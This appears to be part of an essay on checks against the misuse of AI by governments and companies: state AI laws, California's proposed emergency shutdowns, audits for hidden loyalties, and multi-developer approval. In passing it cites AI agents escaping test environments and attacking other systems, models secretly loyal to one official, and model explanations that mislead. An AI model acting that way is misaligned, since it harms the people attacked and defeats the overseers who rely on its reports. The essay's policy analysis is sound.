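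Refusal can also obstruct a legitimate policy. AI Policy Daily's *Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* (2026) relays an Axios report, based on six sources, that Trump approved action in May, August and November 2026 against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did not carry it out. Lutnick reportedly feared a trade war. Whatever his motive, the delay helped the suspected companies. Voters could not easily tell who was responsible, which made his inaction harder to judge than a soldier's open refusal of an unlawful order.

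### What American states can do

State governments have their own legislatures, courts and prosecutors, so a president cannot order them to drop an inquiry. New York has begun registering AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to AI Policy Daily, they must register by 1 January 2027, publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

California passed a similar law in 2025. It protects whistleblowers who disclose serious dangers from frontier models and lets the state's attorney general seek penalties from companies that break it, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025). But companies have to report an incident only if it involves death, injury or an actual catastrophe. They therefore didn't have to report many of the events that most worried people in 2026, such as AI agents escaping their test environments and attacking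 other companies' systems.

Newsom's advisers proposed much stronger powers in November, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Companies would report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. Licensed auditors would test models, and the state could limit the use of AI to design more AI.

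The state could also order a company to shut down a model if officials had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that worked, lift the order when the danger passed, and investigate afterwards.

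None of these proposals is law yet, and California's legislature does not return until 7 December. Wiblin, who campaigns for the proposals, argues in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the state can still move faster than Congress. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, supports the plan, and Democrats hold more than two thirds of the seats in both houses. Congress could override state rules, but Wiblin thinks that is unlikely and sees a court challenge as the bigger risk.

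U.S. state laws limit the federal government only indirectly, because they bind companies. Under the California plan, auditors would give the state their full findings, so federal officials would no longer be the only ones in government who know what the strongest models can do. But California could not make the federal government lift an export order, and it would learn little about how the armed forces use AI.

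California would also become another state with power over AI companies. A governor could shut down a model to look decisive before an election, or threaten a shutdown to get a concession. Newsom is widely expected to run for president. Court review would limit such abuse, but a company could lose days of sales before a judge ruled.

### Foreign governments

A foreign government can refuse to supply a country with equipment or information, or to buy its AI. Forethought's report on coups suggests formalizing some of this power and cites the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which the United States and Britain agreed to cooperate on the atomic bomb and not to use it against anyone else without each other's consent.

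The agreement's later history shows how weak such promises are. The 1946 law that gave civilians control of atomic energy in the United States also stopped most sharing with Britain, which depended on American resources and could not insist on the agreement. An ally that relies on American chips and models would be in a similar position today.

A rival such as China depends less on American permission, so it can compete with or resist the United States more freely. But its rulers face fewer domestic limits, and a government can use its fear of a rival to justify more secrecy. Foreign governments are therefore most useful as a check when they have their own valuable technology and citizens who can restrain them.

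### Forethought's safeguards

Forethought has proposed safeguards for governments' own use of AI, starting with published rules. Under these rules, AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help anyone get around an AI project's security, and government AI should not serve one party's interests. No single person should be able to command enough military AI to stage a coup. The rules would go into contracts and the documents that developers use to train their models.

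One advantage of putting the rules into contracts is that a government cannot change a contract on its own. But Forethought published the idea before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and a company that insists on such limits may now risk exclusion from defence work. The rules are now probably safer in a statute, which would protect the companies that follow them.

Rules don't help if a model only appears to follow them, so Forethought wants independent auditors to look for hidden loyalties. The auditors would need access to the model's internal workings, training data and training code. Forethought also wants developers to take a digital fingerprint of each finished model so that later checks can reveal any changes. Researchers still don't know how to find every hidden loyalty, and the companies being audited have the best methods for finding them.

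Several branches of government should share access to AI, but how widely depends on the capability. Forethought would usually give the public access to strategic advice from AI, and would otherwise limit it to people such as auditors and representatives of all political parties. Hacking abilities would go first to people who protect critical systems. Military capabilities would stay restricted, but several government bodies would oversee them. Legislators could then use a comparable system to question a general's AI-generated plan.

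Governments should also buy military AI from several independent developers. If two models have to approve an action, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of being secretly loyal to a general, the chance that both are is 1 in 2,500. But if the same official pressures both developers, the risks are no longer independent, and the chance could still be close to 2 percent.

In its later article, Forethought adds that agencies should log all their use of AI and that software should flag suspicious cases to a court or congressional committee. AI systems could be easier to audit than people because they create written records as they work. But a model's explanations of its actions can be misleading, so logs of those actions are more reliable.

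### What the checks cost

Every extra approval takes time, and in an emergency a delay can be dangerous. Forethought accepts this and notes that protecting a democracy is useful only if the democracy can survive foreign competition. North and Weingast found that limits on the Crown made England stronger in war. But raising money for a war took months, while an AI system might need to respond to a cyberattack in minutes.

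Requiring several people to approve an action doesn't always slow it down. Suppose an emergency order needs approval from one official, who can be reached within an hour 90 percent of the time and would approve an abusive order 10 percent of the time. If the order instead needed approval from any two of three such officials, acting independently, at least two could be reached within an hour 97 percent of the time, and at least two would approve an abusive order only 3 percent of the time. The second rule is faster and safer, but the added safety disappears if one person appoints all three officials for their loyalty.

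When an action cannot wait even an hour, a government can act first and face review afterwards, as California's plan would allow. This works if the action is easy to reverse. A judge can restore access to a model but cannot undo an attack by autonomous weapons, so such attacks need approval beforehand.

Sharing a dangerous capability also makes a leak more likely. If each organisation with access has an independent 1 percent chance of losing control of it, the chance of at least one leak is about 5 percent with five organisations and 63 percent with 100. For the most dangerous systems, the best number of organisations is probably small but greater than one. Five that do not answer to the same person could watch one another with a fairly low risk of a leak, and adding another 95 would mostly increase the danger.

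### When a check is captured

A check can keep its formal powers after the people it should restrain have taken control of it. In the 1680s the Crown issued new charters to many English towns, which let it exclude its opponents from choosing members of Parliament. These towns elected 104 members, only one of whom belonged to the Whigs, the main opposition party. Parliament still had its powers over taxation, but few of its members would have used them against the king.

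AI auditors face a milder version of this problem. According to CalMatters, Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told California's Senate that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies they assess. Newsom's advisers suggest that the state could assign auditors to companies and revoke the licence of any auditor that loses its independence. Auditors would then depend less on the companies but more on the state. If the officials who assigned auditors wanted favours from the companies, they could send a lenient auditor to one firm and a harsh one to another.

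Choosing auditors at random from a licensed list would make that difficult, and a separate body could decide who stays on the list. Fixed terms and guaranteed budgets would help auditors resist pressure, as secure jobs helped English judges after 1688. A legislature could still abolish these protections, but only by a public vote.
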